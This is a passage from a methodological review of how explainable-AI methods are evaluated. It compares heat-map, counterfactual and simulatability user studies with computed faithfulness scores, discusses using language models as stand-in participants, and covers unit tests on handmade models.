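Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heat maps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. The network was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on another third. For the remaining third, the researchers had slightly altered the pixels to make it wrong. The table gives participants' average accuracy in per cent for general ImageNet photographs and for dogs of 120 breeds.

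| Explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None (label and confidence only) | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map that ignores the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation looks for small regions that keep the network's output high. On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heat map, although one kind was made without using the network. On dog images, people who saw Extremal Perturbation heat maps or similar training images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation.

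Nguyen and colleagues then took the 150 correctly labelled natural photographs from each dataset and correlated people's accuracy with three scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation heat maps. All three scores compare the heat map with a box that annotators drew around the object. The pointing game checks whether the brightest point is inside the box. Intersection over union measures how much the highlighted area overlaps the box. A stricter version counts a heat map as correct if a box around its highlighted area overlaps the annotators' box by more than half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

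These scores measure agreement with annotators, so the result is not evidence against deletion scores or other tests of faithfulness. The comparison is also a weak test of the three scores. Only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of explanation, so the measured accuracy for most photographs had to be 0%, 50% or 100%. With Grad-CAM, people accepted 89% of the correct ImageNet labels. If the true rates for individual photographs varied around that average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.61 with the answers of two people. The observed correlation of 0.22 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.36, which is still modest.

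Another problem is that all the labels were correct, so a heat map that persuaded everyone to accept every label would have done perfectly. Many people also answered correctly when the heat map missed the object, probably because they recognised the object themselves.

Colin, Fel and colleagues set a task that depends more on the explanations in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Their participants had to learn to predict a classifier. They studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and heat maps, predicted its labels for seven new pictures, and did this three times with different pictures. The new pictures came without heat maps. Otherwise, a method whose heat maps secretly encoded the label would have got a perfect result without teaching anyone how the classifier works. The usefulness of a method is

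utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

summarised over the three rounds. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Bold marks the methods that were significantly better than no explanation.

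| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Colin and colleagues compared these values with three faithfulness scores: deletion, insertion, and one that correlates attributions with drops in the model's output. None appeared to predict which methods were useful. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

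The order of the methods also changes between tasks. Saliency ties for last on huskies and wolves but for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect this depends on the size of the relevant features. Saliency breaks up a large background into noisy specks but can pick out the veins of a leaf. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, which suit the background but blur the veins. A faithfulness score that ranked the methods in the same order on both tasks could match people's performance on only one.

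The researchers collected data from 1,150 participants and analysed 723 who passed screening. But the comparison with the scores has only 18 data points, one for each method on each task. Six come from the foxes, where no method helped, and the six for leaves all lie between 1.05 and 1.13. These are too few to rule out a moderate relation between faithfulness scores and usefulness, but they do count against assuming, without a further test, that a heat map with a better deletion score will be more useful.

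Another computed score did predict usefulness. Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that a method highlighted for each of the two classes and used a neural network to estimate how similar they would look to a person. The higher the estimated similarity, the less the heat maps helped. The correlation calculated from the published values is −0.76 over all 18 points, −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. The proposed explanation is that a heat map shows where to look, which doesn't much help someone who can't see how the ears of one fox differ from those of another.

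Colin and colleagues found this relation while trying to explain why heat maps had failed in the same experiments, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks. They also estimated each heat map's complexity by compressing it as a JPEG. Simpler heat maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

Testing one method on one task cost the researchers about $50. This weakens the argument that user studies are too expensive, at least when lay people online are suitable participants.

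### A leaderboard score and Goodhart's law

The public leaderboard for HotpotQA ranks question-answering systems by joint F1, the combined overlap score for answers and supporting sentences. Schuff and colleagues took the output of ten real systems and added five artificial ones, such as a system that gives correct answers with random sentences as explanations. They recruited 75 people on Amazon's crowdwork platform, five per system, and showed each person 25 questions with that system's answers. For every question, participants rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them judge this, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

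The researchers compared these results with the scores using Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the score and the rating put 75% of pairs in the same order. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. The scores for answers better reflected what they were meant to measure. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, grouped them with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. None of the scores for explanations was grouped with a particular rating in this way.

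Earlier work on free-text explanations also found that scores correlate weakly with people's ratings. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Kayser and colleagues, who tested ten scores on three datasets of questions about pictures. The best score had an average correlation of 0.29 with the ratings.

Each system had only five raters, and they did not agree closely. The weighted kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.30 for the helpfulness of explanations and 0.42 for the correctness of answers. Noise may therefore explain some of the low correlations, which Schuff and colleagues appear to have calculated from individual participants' sessions. When the five raters' scores are averaged first, at least one correlation looks stronger than the paper's general conclusion suggests. For the nine real systems in the paper's ranking by joint F1, the published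 averages give a τ of about 0.6 between joint F1 and usability, though nine systems are too few for a precise estimate.

Comparisons between individual systems are even less certain. The artificial system that returned the annotated answers and sentences scored 83.3 out of 100 for usability, while the one that returned correct answers and every sentence from all ten articles scored 85.8. Schuff and colleagues interpret such rankings as a conflict between what the dataset assumes users need and what they actually need. But the 2.5-point gap equals a total of three steps on seven-point scales, across five people answering four questions each.

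Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlations between joint F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, which they moved forward through about three years of submissions. Over that time, the correlations fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

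This could happen on a leaderboard. At first, a system gets a high joint F1 mainly by finding the right answer and the sentences that prove it, which also helps users. Once developers compete for the score, they can also improve their system's rank without helping users, by imitating the annotators' habits, such as which of two equally good sentences the annotators tend to mark.

The falling correlations fit this account, but they could have a simpler cause, which is that scores bunch together as systems improve. The five best real systems in the study had joint F1 values between 0.71 and 0.77, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even if the score reflects quality as well as before. With ten real systems over three years, each window also has only three or four on average, so a negative correlation could easily be due to chance. If Goodhart's law explains the drop, joint F1 should keep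 rising while people's ratings stay the same. Researchers could check this by asking new participants to rate old and new systems side by side.

Either cause is a reason to repeat a validation study from time to time, as Schuff and colleagues recommend. They accept that a new task needs a grace period, because nobody can validate a score until several systems exist to compare. They also expect different groups of users to need different scores, so a result for high-school students might not hold for researchers.

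Schuff and colleagues propose ranking systems on several measures without averaging them, to make leaderboards harder to game. A system belongs to the top group unless another system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The evaluator then removes the top group and repeats the procedure to find the next. This avoids arbitrary weights, but the top group can be too large. When they applied the method to the human results, the top group contained eight of the 15 systems. One of these was the artificial system that gives random answers with the annotated sentences, because no other system required both as little effort and as little time.

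### Scores and ratings for counterfactual explanations

Liedeker and colleagues collected far more ratings for each explanation. They grouped the valid counterfactual explanations from their three datasets by their values on seven scores, then sampled from every group to cover the full variety of scores. This gave 30 explanations each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease. Each of the 167 online participants rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Individual raters still agreed poorly, and even the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable.

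The participants used a four-point scale to answer five questions: whether the class predicted by the model was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into a combined rating.

Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The separate datasets look quite different:

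| Dataset | Main scores that correlated with ratings | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None | |

Diversity correlates negatively on the mushroom dataset and positively on the obesity dataset, and the two largely cancel out when the datasets are combined. A correlation near zero over all 85 explanations can therefore hide correlations within individual datasets. These correlations are of little use to someone with a new dataset, who can't know which direction to expect.

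Even the direction of the mushroom results is uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues read them as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but on their scale 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, participants preferred more and larger changes and gave better ratings to explanations with worse trust scores.

The researchers also asked whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on explanations that it had not learned from. They measured success by

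R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average rating)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have been better. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best overall. Random forests reached 0.33 when they predicted satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations from three scores. The 127 combinations of scores averaged 0.07, and this was the best of them.

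Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the scores can't replace human evaluation, either individually or in combination. Their evidence about combinations is weak because, in each of five rounds of testing, the models learned from only 20 of the 25 heart-disease explanations. With so few cases, negative R² values are to be expected even if the scores contain useful information. For example, if the data were normally distributed and seven scores truly explained 30% of the variation in ratings, a linear regression fitted to 20 cases would still have an average R² of about −0.2 on new cases, because it would also fit the noise.

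The sample was also too small to detect moderate correlations reliably. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation within a dataset only if it was at least 0.50. (For the 25 heart-disease explanations, the usual formula gives a 73% chance at 0.50.) For a true correlation of 0.30, the chance was about one in three. They argue, reasonably, that a score with a correlation below 0.30 would have little practical value. But a score with a correlation of 0.40 could still help to discard poor candidates, and this study would often have missed it.

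One method generated all of the explanations. It searches for a changed input that is close to both the original and typical members of the new class, so it is unlikely to produce the distant or unnatural counterfactuals that should score badly on proximity and closeness. Researchers often use these scores to compare generation methods, and a study of one method can't show how well the scores do that. The participants were lay people who may have known little about mushrooms or heart disease.

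The question about the predicted class is also a problem, because it concerns the model and not the explanation. Someone who thinks the model misjudged a mushroom may give a poor rating even if the explanation is clear, so a combined rating should leave this question out. The question probably doesn't account for the weak correlations, though, since it is only one of five questions and the heart-disease results were weak on all of them.

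The study gives good reason to doubt that any of the seven scores, used alone, closely tracks lay people's ratings on all three datasets. It doesn't settle whether some of the scores could serve as rough filters, or whether they would separate good generation methods from bad ones.

### Studies that found a link

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the faithfulness of explanations directly. They simulated both the curves and the classifier that labelled them, so they knew which stretch of each curve determined its label. The 200 participants saw each curve with a highlighted stretch as the explanation, which overlapped with the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the classifier's label after each guess, and then predicted its labels for 20 more without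 feedback.

People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Poorer explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

Several features of this experiment may explain why it found an effect where others had not. The explanations differed only in correctness, whereas heat maps from different attribution methods also differ in how scattered and complex they are. The differences in correctness were large, while the methods in earlier studies often had similar scores. The participants also couldn't rely on prior knowledge, such as what a wolf looks like. Baer and colleagues offer the same reasons for why the studies by Nguyen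 and Colin found no link. They also cite three experiments in which plainly wrong explanations made people worse at tasks such as identifying birds, though those experiments measured how well people worked with an AI, not how well they understood it.

The result supports the idea that faithfulness matters to users, but it doesn't validate the usual faithfulness scores, because Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a known answer, which nobody has for an ordinary network. A deletion score predicts understanding only if it tracks faithfulness and faithfulness helps people. This experiment tested the second condition, whereas Colin and colleagues tested both at once and could not tell which one had failed. The difference between 85% and 100% was unclear, which suggests that a small lead on a faithfulness score may not matter to users, even if the score is valid.

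Another approach is to make the score resemble the human task. Colin and Baer used human participants to measure simulatability, the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. In the automated version, another model replaces the participant. *ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure that works for both. The person or language model first reads about the task and may get a general explanation of the classifier, then sees examples with the classifier's predictions, and finally predicts the classifier's outputs for new inputs.

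*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies an automated score of this kind by citing an established positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgments of how useful an explanation is. That correlation comes from earlier work, so it doesn't validate the version used here. This version also provides explanations for the new inputs, so an explanation could give away the label, a risk that Colin and colleagues avoided.

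*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends ConSim, warns that language models can also predict well without using the explanations. For example, a language model good at judging reviews could guess most of a review classifier's labels just by reading the reviews. An evaluator can detect some of this by running the test again without explanations and comparing the results. If the explanations improve the language model's predictions, someone still has to test whether they improve people's.

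## What user studies can and cannot validate

The weak correlations between scores and ratings are doubtful evidence against faithfulness scores. A person who sees only an explanation and an output can't tell whether the explanation is faithful, so a low rating doesn't show that a high faithfulness score was wrong.

### Why users can't judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should not use human judgment to test faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to check one or to supply the correct one. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's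 actual reasoning.

The thought experiment by Schuff and colleagues, in which the explanation stays the same while the system behind it changes, shows how this affects a correlation. Suppose classifier A detects pneumonia from the shadow on the lung and classifier B relies on the hospital stamp. Both give the same X-ray an output of 0.90 (an invented figure), and in both cases participants see a heat map that marks the shadow.

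| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| What participants see | Shadow marked, output 0.90 | Shadow marked, output 0.90 |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Fall in output when healthy tissue replaces the shadow | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Apart from random variation, the ratings stay the same, but a valid faithfulness score has to differ. Across many models, the correlation between a perfect faithfulness score and people's ratings would largely depend on whether the models use the evidence people expect. The correlation is positive for models like A, whose faithful heat maps look convincing, but may well be negative for models like B, whose faithful heat maps mark the stamp.

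Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to people's performance on a task. They imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time. With only two labels, a user who chooses the other label whenever punctuation is marked could reach 100%, although the marks don't show how the model works. In a prediction study that showed such a heat map with each new input, marked punctuation would likewise reveal the model's label. Colin and colleagues avoided this risk.

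The argument rules out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, but people can still help test its faithfulness. For example, a user who can edit the X-ray may remove the shadow and notice that B's output stays high. That user is running a removal test by hand and faces all the same problems of choosing what to put in the shadow's place.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a strict yes-or-no standard for faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always contradict it. They instead want criteria for when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. That threshold depends on what someone does with the explanation, so users are relevant to setting it.

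### When user results are the right test

The objection applies only to claims about faithfulness, and researchers often want a score to show more than that. Schuff and colleagues criticize the assumption that explanations with higher scores benefit users more. If a developer argues that doctors will make fewer mistakes with a method because it has the best deletion score, an experiment with doctors is the right test. If the doctors make as many mistakes as before, the claim of benefit fails in that setting, even if the explanations are faithful.

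If a faithfulness score doesn't predict how much an explanation helps users, we can't tell from that alone whether the score mismeasures faithfulness or whether faithful explanations don't necessarily help. The results of Colin and colleagues leave the same question open. People may also misread a faithful explanation. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which irrelevant factors such as word length distorted what people understood from heat maps over text.

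"Benefit" is also ambiguous. People may rate an explanation highly, predict the model's behavior better after seeing it, or make better decisions with it, and an explanation with one of these benefits may not have the others.

### Ratings, predictions and decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food and a question about whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the question incorrectly for a quarter of the plates. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of similar plates and the rest with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

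In the prediction task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendation without an explanation, and 65 saw both kinds of explanation. Bold marks the differences that Buçinca and colleagues count as significant.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
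| Prediction task: trust, from 1 to 5 | **3.55** | 3.40 |
| Prediction task: share who preferred it | **62%** | 38% |
| Prediction task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | **3.68** |
| Decision task: share who preferred it | 37% | **63%** |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | **63%** | 48% |

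People's preference reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient list, although it made them worse at catching the AI's errors. Preference and trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to performance, even within the same task.

The case against measuring prediction accuracy is weaker. Participants did equally well with both explanations in the prediction task, and their overall accuracy in the decision task didn't differ significantly either. The only difference that the prediction task didn't reveal was in decisions about plates that the AI got wrong, and each participant saw just three of those with each kind of explanation. Two explanations are also very few to support a general conclusion, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results.

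Which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. At an AI accuracy of 75%, the table implies that people were right on about 74% of plates with the photographs and 73% with the ingredients. If they kept behaving the same way, they would do better with the ingredients once the AI was right on more than 83% of plates. That threshold depends on the small gap between 78% and 81%, which may be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 75% of plates, about as often as the people who saw the explanations.

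Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can decide about a plate without looking at the explanation. In a further study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay closer attention to the explanations. If so, this standard method of observing users changes what they prefer, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

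### Explanations without content

The chess study by Shymanski and colleagues also found a gap between task results and survey answers. Online participants learned two tactics, forks (attacking two pieces at once) and pins (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one), by practising on up to ten puzzles, and then took a test of up to five. When participants made a mistake in practice, a program recommended the best move. One group received no explanation for the recommendation. Another received a placebic explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

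The score for each puzzle rewards few moves and little time:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For a puzzle solved in two moves, 0.129 corresponds to 30 seconds and 0.102 to 48 seconds. During the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group without explanations. During practice, the placebic group had the highest average and beat the group without explanations, so anyone who measured only assisted performance would have chosen the empty placebic explanations.

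The survey showed no significant differences in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the program or the perceived power of the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that placebic and actionable explanations satisfy people equally. But with 32 and 35 respondents in those two groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. The survey also did not support their broader claim that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

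The test results have weaknesses too. Shymanski and colleagues dropped unfinished, very slow and very error-prone attempts, which left 208 of 371 attempts from 70 people. They appear to have treated attempts by the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too small. They also wrote the explanations themselves, and these taught chess rather than describing a model. The study is therefore better evidence about how to measure learning than about explanation methods. It does show the value of adding a placebic control group to the usual comparison with no explanation.

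### Borrowed protocols and unsuitable measures

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), Sokol and Vogt complain that researchers often reuse questionable study designs from earlier papers or invent new ones. The results then contradict one another and are hard to compare. Researchers may learn little about nurses from a design that suited film reviews and crowdworkers. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues encountered this problem while selecting studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). They kept 82 of 274 papers on healthcare applications. The excluded papers included 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge and another 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation itself.

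Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately, as software engineers do before testing a whole program. Algorithmic tests would check whether the content describes the model correctly, and user studies would check whether the presentation conveys that content. An incorrect explanation is dangerous when it communicates well, and even a correct one is wasted effort if nobody understands it. They cite work in which drawings of decision trees misled people into choosing the top feature as the most important. If researchers had tested only the complete system, they might have blamed the explanation method for a fault in the drawing.

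Two of the shortcuts that Sokol and Vogt derive from this are doubtful. The first is that a new method for producing counterfactual explanations needs only algorithmic tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. Yet Sokol and Vogt also hold that user results tend not to carry over to new contexts, and Liedeker and colleagues later found different correlations on each of three datasets. The second shortcut exempts models that are transparent by design from tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reply to this kind of argument that transparency must itself be verified. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

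Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany where 20 researchers discussed which measures to use. The participants wanted to check fidelity before any user study. They also separated what people say they understand from what they can show they understand, since someone who overestimates their understanding may rely on a system too much. They made a similar distinction between trust, which researchers can't observe directly, and reliance, which they can. One measure of reliance compares a person's estimates before and after seeing the AI's:

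weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a nurse first rates a patient's urgency at 40, sees the AI's rating of 60 and settles on 55, the weight given to the AI's rating is 0.75. A high weight is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong. In the seminar's example of an intensive-care study, nurses choose a patient before and after seeing the AI's ranking, and the researchers report the results separately for correct and incorrect rankings.

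The participants considered the joint performance of person and AI irrelevant to an audit. They prioritised the auditor's actual understanding, the fidelity and stability of the explanations, and how many cases the explanations cover. They also listed the auditor's self-reported trust, which is odd because a good explanation of a discriminatory system should lower that trust.

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why no single set of measures suits every use. An engineer looking for a fault may insist on faithfulness, while a lay person who wants help with a decision may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. People who receive advice from an AI also need to know when it is unsure. Asking them to predict the AI's outputs doesn't test this, so Liao and colleagues suggest asking them to judge from the explanation whether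 a prediction is uncertain.

Liao and colleagues asked experts and crowdworkers which properties of an explanation matter for which uses. This is a sensible way to list candidate properties, but the answers are opinions, and the food experiments show that people may prefer an explanation that helps them less. A lay person's willingness to give up some faithfulness for brevity also doesn't make doing so safe. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example might prefer a short explanation and be misled by it.

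### Language models in place of people

Recruiting suitable people makes user studies expensive, so some researchers have language models rate explanations or do the tasks instead. A model that is given only an explanation and an output has no more access to the explained system than a person does, so it is no better placed to judge whether the explanation is faithful. At best, it can stand in for people on questions that people can answer.

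Some evidence supports using language models in place of people in user studies. According to *XAI-Arena* (2026), studies have found moderate to strong correlations between the judgments of language models and people on tasks such as rating summaries and educational feedback. This doesn't establish that models can rate explanations of other models. *ConSim* relies on an experiment by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions drawn from simulated participants tended to match those of a human study. *ConSim* still treats simulation as an approximation that can justify a later study with people, not as a replacement for one.

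*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that De Bona and colleagues tested a single study in one domain and asked whether the models reproduced its effects, whereas a developer usually needs to rank several explanations. It therefore compares 14 models with people across five user studies, using rank correlations, and analyses when a simulated ranking matches the human one. For two explanations the condition is simple. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average ratings and e₁ and e₂ the model's errors. The order is certain to stay the same if

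|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A model that rates everything one point too high still gets the order right. But in the plate prediction task, people's trust differed by only 0.15 points, so a model that rated the photographs correctly and the ingredient lists 0.2 points too high would reverse the result.

Other findings are less favourable. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people do, a "hyper-accuracy distortion". It also reports that different models gave significantly different answers when given the same written description of a participant. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o could not accurately simulate 30 people. Their task didn't involve explanations of a model, and GPT-4o is an old system, so the result is weak evidence of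 what current models can do. Sokol and Vogt doubt that simulated users will ever give meaningful results, because each setting is too particular, but they offer no experiment to support this.

A language model used as a rater is another computed score, and its settings include the prompt, the description of the participant and the version of the model. It needs the same validation as any other score, with some additions:

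- The human results should be new. A model may have read published studies during training and could repeat their conclusions.
- The people should resemble the intended users. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared model judges with 38 people, at least 32 of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 university students for its user study. Agreement with such groups would not show that a model can stand in for loan applicants.
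- The model should make people's mistakes. To replace participants in the food experiment, it would have to miss more of the AI's errors with ingredient lists than with photographs. A model that judged every plate correctly would find no difference between them.
- Agreeing with people as well as one more person would is not enough. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.1, that person's ratings correlate at only about 0.27 with the average of 24 others, while a perfect substitute would reach 0.85.

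### Matching the study to the claim

The table lists common claims about explanations, a study that could test each one, and evidence that people might mistake for such a test.

| Claim | Study that can test it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Comparison with a known answer, or controlled changes to the input or model | Ratings, or better decisions by users |
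| People find it clear or convincing | Ratings by the intended users, with a placebic control | A simplicity score |
| People understand the model better | Predictions of its outputs for new inputs, with no explanations shown for those inputs | People's own reports that they understand |
| People learn a skill from it | A test without assistance, compared with placebic and no explanations | Results during practice |
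| People make better decisions | The real task with the intended users, reported separately for correct and incorrect AI advice | Preference, trust, or success in predicting the AI |
| Auditors can find faults | Models with planted faults, counting both faults found and false alarms | The auditors' trust in the system |
| Developers can improve the model | Corrections made with and without explanations, then a test of each corrected model on new data | Improvement without a comparison group |
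| A score or a language model can replace one of these studies | Comparison with new human results for the same claim, task and kind of user | Agreement with other scores, or with people on another task |

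## Testing and documenting a score without users

To test a faithfulness score, researchers can build a model whose workings they know, derive the correct explanation from its design, and check which explanations come close to it. User ratings can't validate the score because users don't see how the model works.

### Models built with a known answer

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer checks one small function at a time. Most of their tests pair artificial data with a small neural network whose weights they set by hand to produce a single kind of behaviour. They measure how far a method's attribution is from the expected one, usually by the mean squared error.

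One test concerns features that cancel others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts the risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. Suppose a normal temperature lowers the output by 3 and the drug cancels this effect, so a patient with both gets 0, the same as a blank record. With M for the model's output, the expected attributions are

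drug = M(temperature and drug) − M(temperature only) = 0 − (−3) = +3

temperature = M(temperature only) − M(blank) = −3 − 0 = −3

These formulas remove the drug first and then the temperature. Reversing the order gives a different answer, and so does averaging the two orders, as the bank's method for credit refusals would. The last column gives each answer's infidelity when the evaluator removes one feature at a time.

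| Order of removal | Temperature | Drug | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug first (expected answer) | −3 | +3 | 4.5 |
| Temperature first | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Average of both orders | −1.5 | +1.5 | 2.25 |

A constructed model can therefore test both explanation methods and scores. This version of infidelity doesn't rank the expected answer first. It gives its best possible value, 0, to an attribution of 0 for the temperature and +3 for the drug, which matches none of the three rows. But that is a fault in the score only if the expected answer is correct.

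A second test casts doubt on this. In this test, one feature changes the weight of another, as when a client's age group determines how much salary counts towards a credit score, and the formulas remove the continuous feature (the salary) first. A cancelling feature is a special case that changes the other feature's weight to 0, so the two tests imply different "correct" answers for the hospital model, −3 and +3 by the first and 0 and 0 by the second.

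The choice of order affects which methods do well. The table gives some of the errors Lee and colleagues measured, where lower is better. The last column comes from ordinary networks they trained to imitate the cancelling behaviour.

| Method | Cancelling, handmade | Changing weights, handmade | Cancelling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
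| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.574 |

On the handmade cancelling model, Integrated Gradients attributes zero to both features of a cancelled pair because the gradients there are zero. Lee and colleagues treat this as a known weakness of gradient-based methods. But zero is the expected answer if the evaluator removes the continuous feature first, as in the second test, so Integrated Gradients has no error on that test. Shapley value sampling estimates the average over all removal orders, so it is partly wrong on both tests. The first test's order is a sensible choice for someone who wants an explanation to reveal that two features conflict, but the model's design doesn't dictate that order.

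KernelSHAP's large error probably comes from using too few samples, in which case a larger sample would reduce it. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that methods that fit a linear model, as KernelSHAP does, struggle when the network is not linear. But KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values as equivalent in expectation, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 looks more like sampling error.

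The most convincing test is one where the order doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some features add the same amount to the total for every class, so they never affect the predicted probabilities. Any reasonable specification gives such features an importance of zero. Captum, a widely used software library, includes a version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. This version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied at the wrong point. When they followed the original paper's advice, the error fell to zero.

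### From handmade models to ordinary ones

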